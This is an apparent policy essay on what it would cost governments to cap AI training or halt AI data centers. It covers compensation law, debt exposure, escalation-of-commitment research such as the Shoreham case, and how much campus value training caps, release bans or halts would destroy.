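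World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that Germany agreed to pay €1.425 billion to the Swedish company Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including an international arbitration claim by Vattenfall, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

An earlier law had given each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, and the government paid companies mainly for the amounts they could no longer use, not for the full value of their plants. RWE (2021) said it would receive €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about €860 million for 25.9 million megawatt-hours. It received only about €20 million more for investments that the 2011 decision had made pointless. The electricity rights came from its Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had not run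 since 1988, so RWE was paid for a legal right rather than a working reactor.

Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that the settlement did not change the closure date. Germany decided to close the plants first, then spent ten years arguing about compensation, which came to about €29 per resident. Compensation therefore need not prevent restraint. But paying the full cost of one $100 billion AI campus would take more than 30 times what Germany paid in the whole settlement.

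The German case also suggests avoiding licenses that let AI developers use a fixed amount of computation for training over several years, because a later cut could leave developers with unused rights to claim compensation for. A general permit to operate a data center doesn't grant a fixed amount of computation.

### A training cap and a canceled lease

Under American law, whether the government must pay would depend heavily on how it acted and what it had promised.

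| Action | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A nationwide cap on training runs | Usually no compensation |
| The same cap, after an agency had contractually assumed the risk of such a rule | Cap stands, but the government pays damages |
| A cap that covers only tenants on federal land | A stronger claim, because the government is targeting its own contracts |
| Early cancellation of a lease | Damages, unless the lease allows it |
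| Seizure of the chips | Compensation, usually at market value |

A company could challenge even the nationwide cap, and the dispute might take years. But a court would be more likely to award the company money afterwards than to block the law. Because of this legal risk, officials have reason to write a training cap broadly and to read their existing contracts first.

Canceling a lease could be much more expensive because damages are meant to put the company where it would have been if the government had kept its promise. For a finished campus, that could include the cost of the buildings and any lost profits the company could prove. Federal purchasing contracts often let the government end them early for a limited payment. A similar clause in the Paducah lease would greatly reduce the cost of canceling it.

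### How much American growth depends on AI

Even if the government owed companies nothing, restraint could hurt the wider economy. In the most widely quoted estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He doubted, however, that the economy would have stopped growing without that investment.

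The 92 percent figure exaggerates dependence on AI because it includes ordinary software and office computers, and because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, the national accounts add $30,000 of investment and subtract $30,000 of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American output until someone uses the chip.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, estimates how much AI investment contributes to growth after accounting for imports. It adds up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment. According to its estimates, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports,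 but only 0.14 points afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of the 2.1 percent growth rate.

 The economists caution that national statistics have no separate category for AI, so both results depend on which kinds of spending they included.

The US economy grew at a 3.4 percent annual pace in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4 percent pace (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But revised figures in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser 2026) show that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as the related imports subtracted.

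Much of the production lost to a training cap would be in foreign chip and server factories. A halt on data center construction would hurt more American workers than a training cap would, although other builders might hire some of them. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that the boom is drawing construction workers and chips away from other industries.

A fall in share prices could do more damage. Baker attributes much of the recent growth in consumer spending to stock gains, so a limit that sharply reduced the value of AI companies could make households spend less. The import-adjusted estimates do not include that effect.

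Politicians already use growth as an argument against regulation. In November 2025 Trump said AI investment was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world and warned that differing state rules could slow it, according to Mugglehead. He could make that argument whether or not the government had subsidized the investment.

### The debt behind the buildout

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg 2026) summarizes the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, its first to examine data center borrowing closely. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of 2026 borrowing by nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

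Bloomberg and the Fed both put large technology companies' future commitments at more than $3 trillion. These commitments do not count as debt, but they let developers with weaker credit borrow on the credit of a company like Microsoft. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest debt, so a limit on AI could cause losses outside the AI industry.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The banks would probably lose less than that under a training cap, because most large technology companies and utilities would keep earning money from other customers. The article also reports that the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient.

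European authorities have similar concerns. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that "circular financing", in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another, makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

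### Would governments rescue the industry?

Some critics think a rescue has already begun. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a struggling company cash or credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The paper classes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a covert bailout. The bill, which the Senate passed in November 2026, would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. The paper also cites financial regulators' decision in August to exempt some data center debt from important requirements.

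The bill's quicker permits also help healthy companies and other industries, so calling it a bailout is a stretch. Its exemption for debt matters more for later restraint. If the exemption spreads risky data center loans through the financial system, more institutions will lose money when AI companies do, and the government will have more reason to step in.

An overt rescue would be unpopular with people in both parties. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse one. On the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the danger to the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009, which helped create the Tea Party movement. But Washington carried out those rescues despite the anger because it feared the whole banking system would collapse.

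Expecting a rescue does not necessarily make restraint less likely, because a government could cap training and then lend to threatened banks or insurers without lifting the cap. Germany similarly paid its utilities and still closed the reactors. The greater danger is that officials would find it quicker and cheaper to lift the cap than to lend.

### Using support to obtain safety conditions

Support also gives governments something to bargain with. A company that wants land, a grid connection or an export license may accept conditions it would otherwise fight. Governments already attach such conditions for national security. Chipmakers that take grants under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act must not significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can recover the whole grant if they do. Chip export licenses for Gulf buyers have included security and reporting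 requirements.

Conditions about dangerous models are much rarer. The model evaluations in President Biden's revoked order on federal land came closest. Britain and the EU have attached no comparable conditions to their support for data centers.

Most recent proposals also concern security. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location data would help officials find smuggled chips. If a training cap ever applied abroad, inspectors could also use the data to find large clusters, though not to learn what the chips were training.

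A lease could go further and require the tenant to admit inspectors, report large training runs and stop those runs without compensation if the government lawfully ordered it to. The company would then bear the risk of new rules, which the government bore in *Winstar*. Such a clause could also make inspections easier to defend, since the Supreme Court said in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that governments may generally require access as a condition of a permit or benefit, as long as the access relates closely to the purpose of that permit or benefit.

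Companies would want something in return, such as lower rent, because their lenders would charge more for the added risk. A badly written clause could also backfire. If a lease said a tenant could train models up to a certain size, the tenant might later argue that the government had promised to allow training up to that size.

Conditions also bind only companies that need the support. Google or Meta could easily turn down a small grant, but they couldn't quickly buy a substitute for a grid connection. States that compete for data centers have less leverage, because a developer can choose the state with the fewest conditions. National governments can insist on conditions more easily, especially when they control something scarce, such as American chips.

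Governments can still attach conditions to some of this support. The Energy Department could add safety conditions to the leases it has yet to sign, and Britain could add them to its definition of "strategic" data centers. The U.S. government could make any extension of G42's export exemption depend on inspections of the largest training runs.

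## What research on failing public projects predicts

A government may continue a project even when the law would let it withdraw cheaply. Psychologists attribute this partly to escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more and more in a failing course of action. Political scientists also point to policy feedback, in which a program creates beneficiaries who then organize to keep it.

Escalation research covers projects that fail, but an AI data center could be profitable when a government decides to restrain it. Policy feedback research therefore applies better to most of the buildout, although escalation may still affect officials who have personally promoted the buildout.

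### Two classic experiments

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research. The other half read that someone else had already chosen. Staw then showed all the students five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

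| Average given to the division chosen first | It had done badly | It had done well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

Students who had made the first choice gave the struggling division over $3.5 million more than students who had not. Both groups could reasonably think that a struggling division needs more money, so that reason doesn't explain the difference. Staw concluded that people invest more partly to prove that their first decision was right.

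In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether money already spent affects behavior outside a questionnaire. They randomly charged people buying season tickets at a university theater $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

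The theater result is weaker than its fame suggests. The final sample had only 54 people, and the differences are statistically significant by the usual standard only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction.

A questionnaire by Arkes and Blumer produced a much larger effect. They asked students to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, after a competitor had started selling a better one. When the company had already spent most of its $10 million budget on the plane, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on it. Students in the first situation also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, 41 out of 100 versus 34. An official who has backed a data center might similarly judge the evidence about it too favorably,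 though the study did not test judgments about danger.

In the plane story, the company that had spent the most was also closest to finishing, so either factor could explain people's choices. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two in 1993, they found that closeness to completion influenced people's decisions and that money spent had little effect.

### Later studies are mixed

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more to divisions that were doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice. Unlike Staw's students, however, they did not have to briefly justify their choice in writing. Having to defend a choice may be part of why people stick to it, and politicians constantly have to defend theirs.

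In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) also found no escalation, even among people responsible for a choice that had gone badly. But *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news involved a financial loss.

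Some evidence for sunk cost effects comes from experiments with real effort. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery and could then switch to a better one, but 23 percent kept the worse lottery. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to overvalue what they own.

The best-known summary of the research is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of many studies. It found that sunk costs and personal responsibility both tend to increase escalation, while information about better uses of the money tends to reduce it. A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and this one predates the Polish replication.

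The effect is probably real but less dependable than Staw's table suggests. Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that most of the experiments describe a simple project at a single moment. Real officials have advisers, opponents and years to change their minds, but they also have an audience, which could make escalation worse. Mattei (2026) found in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* that people persisted mainly to protect their reputations and relationships, and that escalation faded without an audience or obligation.

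### Shoreham: a finished reactor that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility east of New York City, built a nuclear plant at Shoreham that never operated commercially. When LILCO announced the project in 1966, it expected the plant to cost $75 million. Over the next 23 years, the cost rose to more than $5 billion. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) uses the plant to study how escalation works.

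Consumer prices nearly quadrupled in that time, and LILCO made the reactor about 50 percent larger. Together, those changes would have raised the cost to around $430 million, less than a tenth of the final figure.

LILCO had good reasons to start the plant, because demand for electricity on Long Island was growing fast and utilities expected nuclear power to be cheap. LILCO then enlarged the reactor and planned others at Lloyd Harbor and Jamesport, which led to criticism, delay and higher costs, according to Newsday. The 1973 oil crisis gave LILCO a new reason to continue, because the company burned a lot of oil, but it also slowed the growth in demand that had justified the plant.

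Shoreham's cost approached $2 billion in the late 1970s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal regulators required expensive changes to reactors. By then, abandoning Shoreham would have caused a loss large enough to threaten LILCO. According to Rumsey (2011), state regulators kept approving rate increases during construction, which made it easier for the company to postpone a decision.

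In 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15-1 that the county could not be safely evacuated after an accident. LILCO finished the plant the following year anyway. William Catacosinos, who became chairman in 1984, cut jobs and suspended the dividend but kept seeking an operating license. The company now needed only that license to start earning money from the plant, so it had a stronger financial reason to continue than it had halfway through construction.

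Governor Mario Cuomo, who took office in 1983, refused to cooperate with the evacuation plan that LILCO needed for its license. In 1988 the state prepared a $7.8 billion bid to take over the whole company and set a deadline of midnight on May 25, according to Time. Ninety minutes after the deadline, the two sides announced that LILCO would give up the plant for $1.

In return, the state guaranteed LILCO rate increases of 5 percent in each of the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Compounded, those increases total almost 16 percent. The legislature did not approve that version, and the two sides signed a revised agreement in February 1989. Federal regulators licensed Shoreham for full power that April, but the closure went ahead.

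LILCO reported spending $5.6 billion to build the plant and $965 million on closing it and related property costs, according to a New York State Comptroller audit. The total is about $6,500 for each of its roughly one million customers. Shareholders absorbed part of the cost because regulators had ruled that LILCO wasted about $1.4 billion during construction. Customers paid most of the rest and, according to an opinion essay in Newsday, are still paying.

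The theory fits LILCO's behavior well, but it does not explain why New York closed the plant. A nuclear executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer had predicted that once the concrete was in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us." New York stopped Shoreham over safety when nearly all the money had been spent. Closing it was easier because the state had not paid for the plant and could spread the loss over years of electricity bills. It also helped that nobody relied on Shoreham's power, whereas customers would rely on a working AI campus.

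### Overruns and early lock-in

Most big projects cost more than planned, though few overrun as badly as Shoreham did. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, has collected data on more than 16,000 projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent met both their budget and schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
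|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120 percent |
| Information technology | 73 percent |
| Rail | 39 percent |
| Roads | 16 percent |
| Power transmission | 8 percent |
| Solar power | 1 percent |

The list has no separate entry for data centers. Data centers may do better than most large projects because builders can repeat the same design across a campus, and Flyvbjerg credits repetition for solar power's small overruns. New nuclear reactors built to power them would be much riskier.

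A project can go over budget without escalation. Flyvbjerg blames many overruns on estimates that were too low from the start, either because planners were optimistic or because promoters wanted approval. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that comparing the final cost with an early estimate can mislead, because the plans often change in between. When a private campus goes over budget, its investors bear the cost unless the government has guaranteed their loans.

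Lock-in can begin before construction. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) studied two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the HSL-South high-speed line. They looked for signs of lock-in such as sunk costs, a need to justify earlier choices, and the early rejection of alternatives. They found lock-in both before and after the formal decision to build. By the time of that decision, politicians were so attached to their preferred plans that they had little real choice.

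That seems to conflict with how easily governments have stopped unbuilt data centers. But each Dutch railway was a single national project, and canceling it would have meant abandoning its goal. The US Energy Department could turn down bids at Oak Ridge and still pursue campuses in Ohio and Kentucky. Governments may therefore become locked into the policy of expanding AI computing long before they are locked into a particular site.

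### When continuing makes sense

Continuing with an expensive project is not always a mistake. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon give three reasons why a rational person might take past spending into account:

- Past spending can carry information, for instance about how close a project is to success.
- Someone who finishes what they start can gain a reputation that attracts partners.
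- Someone who has already spent most of their money or time may be unable to afford an alternative.

Virginia's governor made a similar argument about reputation when she defended the data center tax exemption.

A series of reasonable decisions can also produce a large loss. Suppose a plant will be worth $3 billion when finished, and every year the engineers estimate that finishing it will take another $1 billion. Continuing looks profitable each time, but if the estimate is wrong five years in a row, the company will have spent $5 billion on a $3 billion plant. At some point, the company should stop trusting the estimate. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model that produced apparent escalation without any decision error.

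This makes escalation hard to diagnose from the outside. The owner of a finished AI campus would keep running it as long as revenue exceeded operating costs, even if the owner regretted building it. But that calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company, which is why a government would want to step in.

### Programs that create their own defenders

The political scientist Paul Pierson set out the theory of policy feedback in a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*. A program gives some people a benefit to protect, and sometimes the money and organization to do so. These beneficiaries notice any cut immediately, while the taxpayers who fund the program each pay too little to care much.

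Pierson's 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* compares Ronald Reagan's attempts to cut social programs with Margaret Thatcher's. Reagan made only modest cuts to Social Security, on which tens of millions of Americans relied. Thatcher cut Britain's earnings-related state pension much more deeply in 1986, when the program was only eight years old and few retired people had built up large benefits.

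Loudoun County, Virginia, is already closer to Reagan's position, because its budget relies on data center taxes. Most rural Texas counties where data centers are planned are closer to Thatcher's, since they have received little from the industry so far. The theory predicts that resistance to restraint will grow as more campuses open and start paying taxes.

Feedback can also weaken a program, most easily when people can see what it costs them. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health program for older Americans, and charged better-off retirees up to $800 a year to help pay for it. Retirees protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. Programs are also vulnerable when they are new or when their beneficiaries are few and unpopular.

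Support for data centers has several of these weaknesses. Much of it is recent, and its direct beneficiaries are a few rich companies. Households have started to connect data centers with their electricity bills, and opposition has risen sharply. But the largest companies already had plenty of political influence before this support, so they do not need a subsidy program to organize them.

Ordinary users of AI could become a much larger group of defenders. They would probably fight a shutdown that took away tools they use every day. A training cap would leave existing models running and deprive users only of future improvements. Because people tend to defend what they already have more strongly than what they might get later, a training cap should be politically easier to adopt than a shutdown.

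### How well does the theory fit AI?

Officials who personally chose and announced a project most resemble Staw's students. President Trump launched Stargate at the White House, and British ministers promised thousands of jobs in their Growth Zones. Restraint could make these officials look as if they had chosen badly, even where the government has spent nothing.

The theory fits less well where private companies have paid for almost everything. When Congress debated the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, one senator said stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." Officials could not say that about most AI campuses, but they could still call idle chips a waste, and people dislike waste for its own sake. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three earlier studies of that dislike.

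The larger problem is that a government might restrain AI because a model was dangerous, even though the data center that trained it was full and profitable. In the classic experiments, by contrast, people kept investing in something that had performed badly or had little chance of commercial success. An official who hesitated to act then would be weighing real benefits against an uncertain danger. The official might weigh them badly, but escalation research cannot show that hesitating is irrational.

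Shoreham is a partial exception because safety was central to its closure. Indian Point may be a better comparison for a working campus. This nuclear plant north of New York City supplied about a quarter of the power used by the city and Westchester County. In 2017 Governor Andrew Cuomo, Mario's son, reached an agreement with its owner, Entergy, to close it over safety concerns, and the last reactor shut down in 2021. Entergy said low electricity prices had also made the plant less attractive to run. AI companies might similarly accept restraint more readily during a slump, though governments would then face more pressure to rescue them.

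Escalation could still affect how officials judge danger. If past spending makes people too optimistic about a project, a minister who has promoted data centers might be slow to believe warnings about the models they train. One remedy is to have someone else assess the warnings. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied a working organization and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. Britain has moved in the opposite direction by giving one department responsibility for both AI policy and business.

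### Do new leaders find it easier to withdraw?

If people commit more to failing projects to justify their own earlier decisions, a new leader should find it easier to drop a predecessor's project. The cases only weakly support this prediction.

| Leader and decision | Made the original commitment? | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|
| UK Labour government, Edinburgh supercomputer | No | Canceled it within a month, then revived the plan |
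| Trump, Biden's federal land order | No | Revoked it but kept offering land |
| Bob Ferguson, Washington State's tax exemption | No | Ended it for replacement equipment |
| Abigail Spanberger, Virginia's tax exemption | No | Defended it |
| Andy Burnham, UK Growth Zones | No | Kept them |
| Greg Abbott, Texas data centers | Yes | Paused approvals and turned against the tax break |
| Angela Merkel, German reactors | Yes | Closed them after first extending their lives |
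| Trump, Stargate | Yes | Kept promoting it |

Of the five leaders who inherited support, two withdrew at least part of it, two kept it, and Trump kept the benefits but dropped the conditions. Two of the three leaders who had made the commitment themselves reversed it. These eight cases were chosen for other reasons, so they cannot establish whether leaders who inherit support are more likely to withdraw it. Party loyalty also complicates the comparison, since Burnham inherited the zones from his own party.

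Outside events seem to have mattered at least as much as who made the original decision. Merkel changed course after the Fukushima accident, and Abbott did so as an election approached. Cuomo and Catacosinos both inherited the Shoreham plant, but Cuomo opposed it, while Catacosinos, whose company might go bankrupt without it, spent four years trying to open it.

A new leader may also want to withdraw but be unable to, like the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh whose state had to honor his predecessor's renewable power contracts. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November 2026 election, will face a similar limit when she becomes governor of Texas in January 2027. She made none of Abbott's promises to the industry, but she has said she cannot stop data centers that already have permits.

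## Whether AI data centers could be put to other uses

An AI data center could keep most of its value under a limit on training, because the same chips can run existing models for customers. A halt to all AI computing would destroy most of that value, since no other industry needs so many AI chips. The building and its power connection last longer than the chips and would suit more buyers, but they make up only about a third of the data center's cost.

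### What a gigawatt costs

A data center with 1 gigawatt of power for its computers costs about $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Computing equipment accounts for $30 billion, and the building, cooling, electrical systems, labor and land for the other $14 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a higher estimate for data centers that use Nvidia's next generation of chips.

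Bernstein, an investment research firm, put the cost of a gigawatt at only $35 billion, with GPUs making up 39 percent, according to the blog Techflie (2025). The gap may be partly due to what each estimate includes. Epoch AI's figure falls to about $30 billion if the gigawatt includes power for cooling as well as for computers.

| Part | Share of cost | Rough useful life | Most likely other use |
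|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39 percent | 3 to 6 years, disputed | Running existing models |
| Networking | 10 to 15 percent | 5 to 6 years | Linking chips for inference |
| Power and cooling equipment | Close to a third | 10 to 30 years | Another data center, or resale |
| Building and land | 10 to 15 percent | Up to 40 years for the building | Another data center or a factory |

The power and cooling share comes from Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The networking and building shares come from a less reliable compilation, EA Crux Project's *AI Megaproject Infrastructure*. The shares do not add up exactly because the table mixes estimates and leaves out smaller items.

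### How quickly the chips lose value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A company that spreads the cost of $30 billion of equipment over six years records $5 billion a year. If it used three years instead, it would record $10 billion a year and report much lower profits.

Investors disagree about how long the depreciation period should be. In November 2025 Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the largest technology companies of using periods that were too long, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers use its chips for four to six years. Earlier that year, Meta had lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon had shortened it for some of its own from six years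 to five.

Burry's critics can point out that old AI chips still earn money, but a chip can stay in use while its rental price falls. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in late 2025 that customers had booked all its A100s, a model Nvidia introduced in 2020. In June 2025 Amazon cut its rental price for servers with H100 chips by about 44 percent, roughly two years after it began renting them out.

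New chips also improve faster at some jobs than at others. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Older chips are therefore falling behind especially fast at inference, which is the work most of them would have to do if a government limited training.

How long the chips last greatly affects the cost of owning a data center. Epoch AI models the annual cost of a 1-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Even by the companies' own accounts, the equipment loses about half its value in three years, so owners might blame a new law for losses they would have suffered anyway.

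### What else the chips could do

The easiest alternative to training is inference, and in 2026 the leading developers did not have enough chips for it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers hit usage limits and outages that April. Part of the shortage was deliberate. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief said the company would reserve a minimum amount of computing for model development, even if that made it harder to serve customers.

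A data center built for training can also be rented to a rival. According to a newsletter by Parekh, SpaceX rented Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and had been used to train the Grok models. Anthropic may also use some of those chips for training, so the deal doesn't show that serving customers' requests alone could use the site's full capacity.

Safety work could use some of the freed capacity. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If half of a campus's computing needed such monitoring, the monitoring would use the equivalent of a tenth of the campus's capacity.

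If a data center built for training were used for inference instead, its chips would still work, but some of its network would be underused. Most models can run on a single rack or less, so many of the fast links that let racks train a model together would carry little traffic.

Scientific computing is a much smaller market. Many simulations, such as those of nuclear weapons or the climate, need numbers accurate to about 16 digits, while AI models work well with far less precise ones. Chip designers have sometimes sacrificed high-precision performance to fit in more AI arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 does about 1.3 trillion high-precision calculations a second, while the older H100 does 34 trillion. Some of Nvidia's other recent chips are better at this work, and programmers can partly imitate high precision on AI hardware.

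Even with suitable chips, scientists could not use a whole campus or pay for it. El Capitan, the US government supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, draws about 30 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt campus uses as much power as about 33 such machines. Electricity alone would cost about $590 million a year on Epoch AI's assumptions, compared with around $9 billion for the entire annual budget of the US National Science Foundation.

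Ordinary cloud services, such as hosting websites and databases, have far more customers. But GPUs are poorly suited to most of this work, so a cloud company would have to replace them, and they are the most expensive equipment in the building.

### What else the building and its power could do

AI data centers are poorly suited to ordinary servers because they are built to supply much more power to each rack. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a typical cloud rack draws around 10 kilowatts and is cooled by air. A cloud company that replaced each AI rack with an ordinary one would use about a twelfth of the power the owner had paid to connect, and would probably have to add fans and air handlers.

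Remote sites are another problem for cloud companies, which prefer to group several data centers near big cities so that one can take over when another fails. AI developers have instead chosen sites where they can get a gigawatt of power, often in states like Texas with plenty of natural gas, as Epoch AI explains. Distance matters less for chatbots, because sending a request across the country adds a few hundredths of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to write.

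A data center owner with its own power plant and a grid connection could sell the electricity instead of using it. A 1-gigawatt plant that sold its full output all year at $50 per megawatt-hour would take in $438 million before paying for fuel. That is about 5 percent of the annual cost of owning the data center.

Selling power makes more sense as a temporary measure. During a Texas heat wave in August 2023, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use and selling electricity back, which was more than the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. An AI data center that was shut down briefly could do the same if its power contracts allowed resale.

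### What happened to the cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines are the best evidence on reusing sites because, like AI data centers, they combine specialized chips with large power connections. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that left bankruptcy in January 2024, agreed that June to lease 200 megawatts to CoreWeave for 12 years. The deal later grew to about 590 megawatts. Another miner, IREN, signed a $9.7 billion contract in November 2025 to provide Microsoft with AI computing at IREN's site in Childress, Texas.

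The miners reused the land, the substations and their right to draw power, but not the mining machines, which can do only the calculation that bitcoin requires. Most of the buildings also lacked the cooling and backup power that AI customers expect. IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment for its Microsoft contract. At 200 megawatts, that is $29 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates for a new site. The old mine saved IREN time and gave it a grid connection, but it saved hardly any money on computers.

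These conversions also moved sites from a less profitable use to a more profitable one. Converting an AI campus after a halt would do the opposite, and the AI companies that now pay the most for large power connections would have left the market. A factory or an ordinary data center would still pay something for the campus's connection, but probably much less than AI companies pay today.

The end of Ethereum mining more closely resembles a sudden halt. Miners of the cryptocurrency used GPUs until September 2022, when its developers switched to a system that needs no mining. This immediately ended the GPUs' main source of income. Many miners sold them cheaply to gamers, and a few rented them out for graphics or AI. The GPUs kept some value because they had other uses. AI chips might too after a halt, but gamers could not run a 120-kilowatt rack of them at home.

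### How much value would restraint destroy?

The loss depends heavily on how much of a campus's computing goes to research and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

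Epoch AI found that the final training of new models used under 25 percent of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models used the rest.

The estimates below cover a 1-gigawatt campus and make these assumptions:

- The campus is new and worth the $44 billion it cost.
- A cap on the largest training runs stops a quarter of its research computing.
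- A ban on releasing new models above a threshold makes 80 percent of the research pointless, while work on safety and smaller models continues.
- Chips that lose their research work move to inference and earn half as much.
- After a halt to all AI computing, the owner recovers 10 percent of the value of the computing equipment and half the value of everything else.

If half the computing goes to research, the cap stops a quarter of that half, or 12.5 percent of all the computing. The chips that did this work then earn half as much, so the campus loses about 6 percent of its value. In the last column, the split is the same but the campus is three years old. It is worth $26.9 billion after spreading the equipment's cost over six years and all other costs over 20.

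| Restraint | Loss if half the computing is research | Loss if two-thirds is research | Loss at a three-year-old campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Ban on releasing new models | $8.8 billion | $11.7 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Halt to all AI computing | $34 billion | $34 billion | $19.5 billion |

At a new campus with an even split, the halt costs about 12 times as much as the cap. The last three assumptions are guesses, but large changes to them would not alter the ranking. If inference paid as well as research, the cap would cost the owner nothing. If freed chips earned nothing, the cap would cost $5.5 billion, still far less than a halt.

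A campus used only for the largest training runs would lose much more. A cap would displace all its work, and if the replacement work earned half as much, the campus would lose $22 billion. Every loss under the cap and the release ban could be somewhat larger than the table shows, because operating costs would stay about the same as revenue fell.

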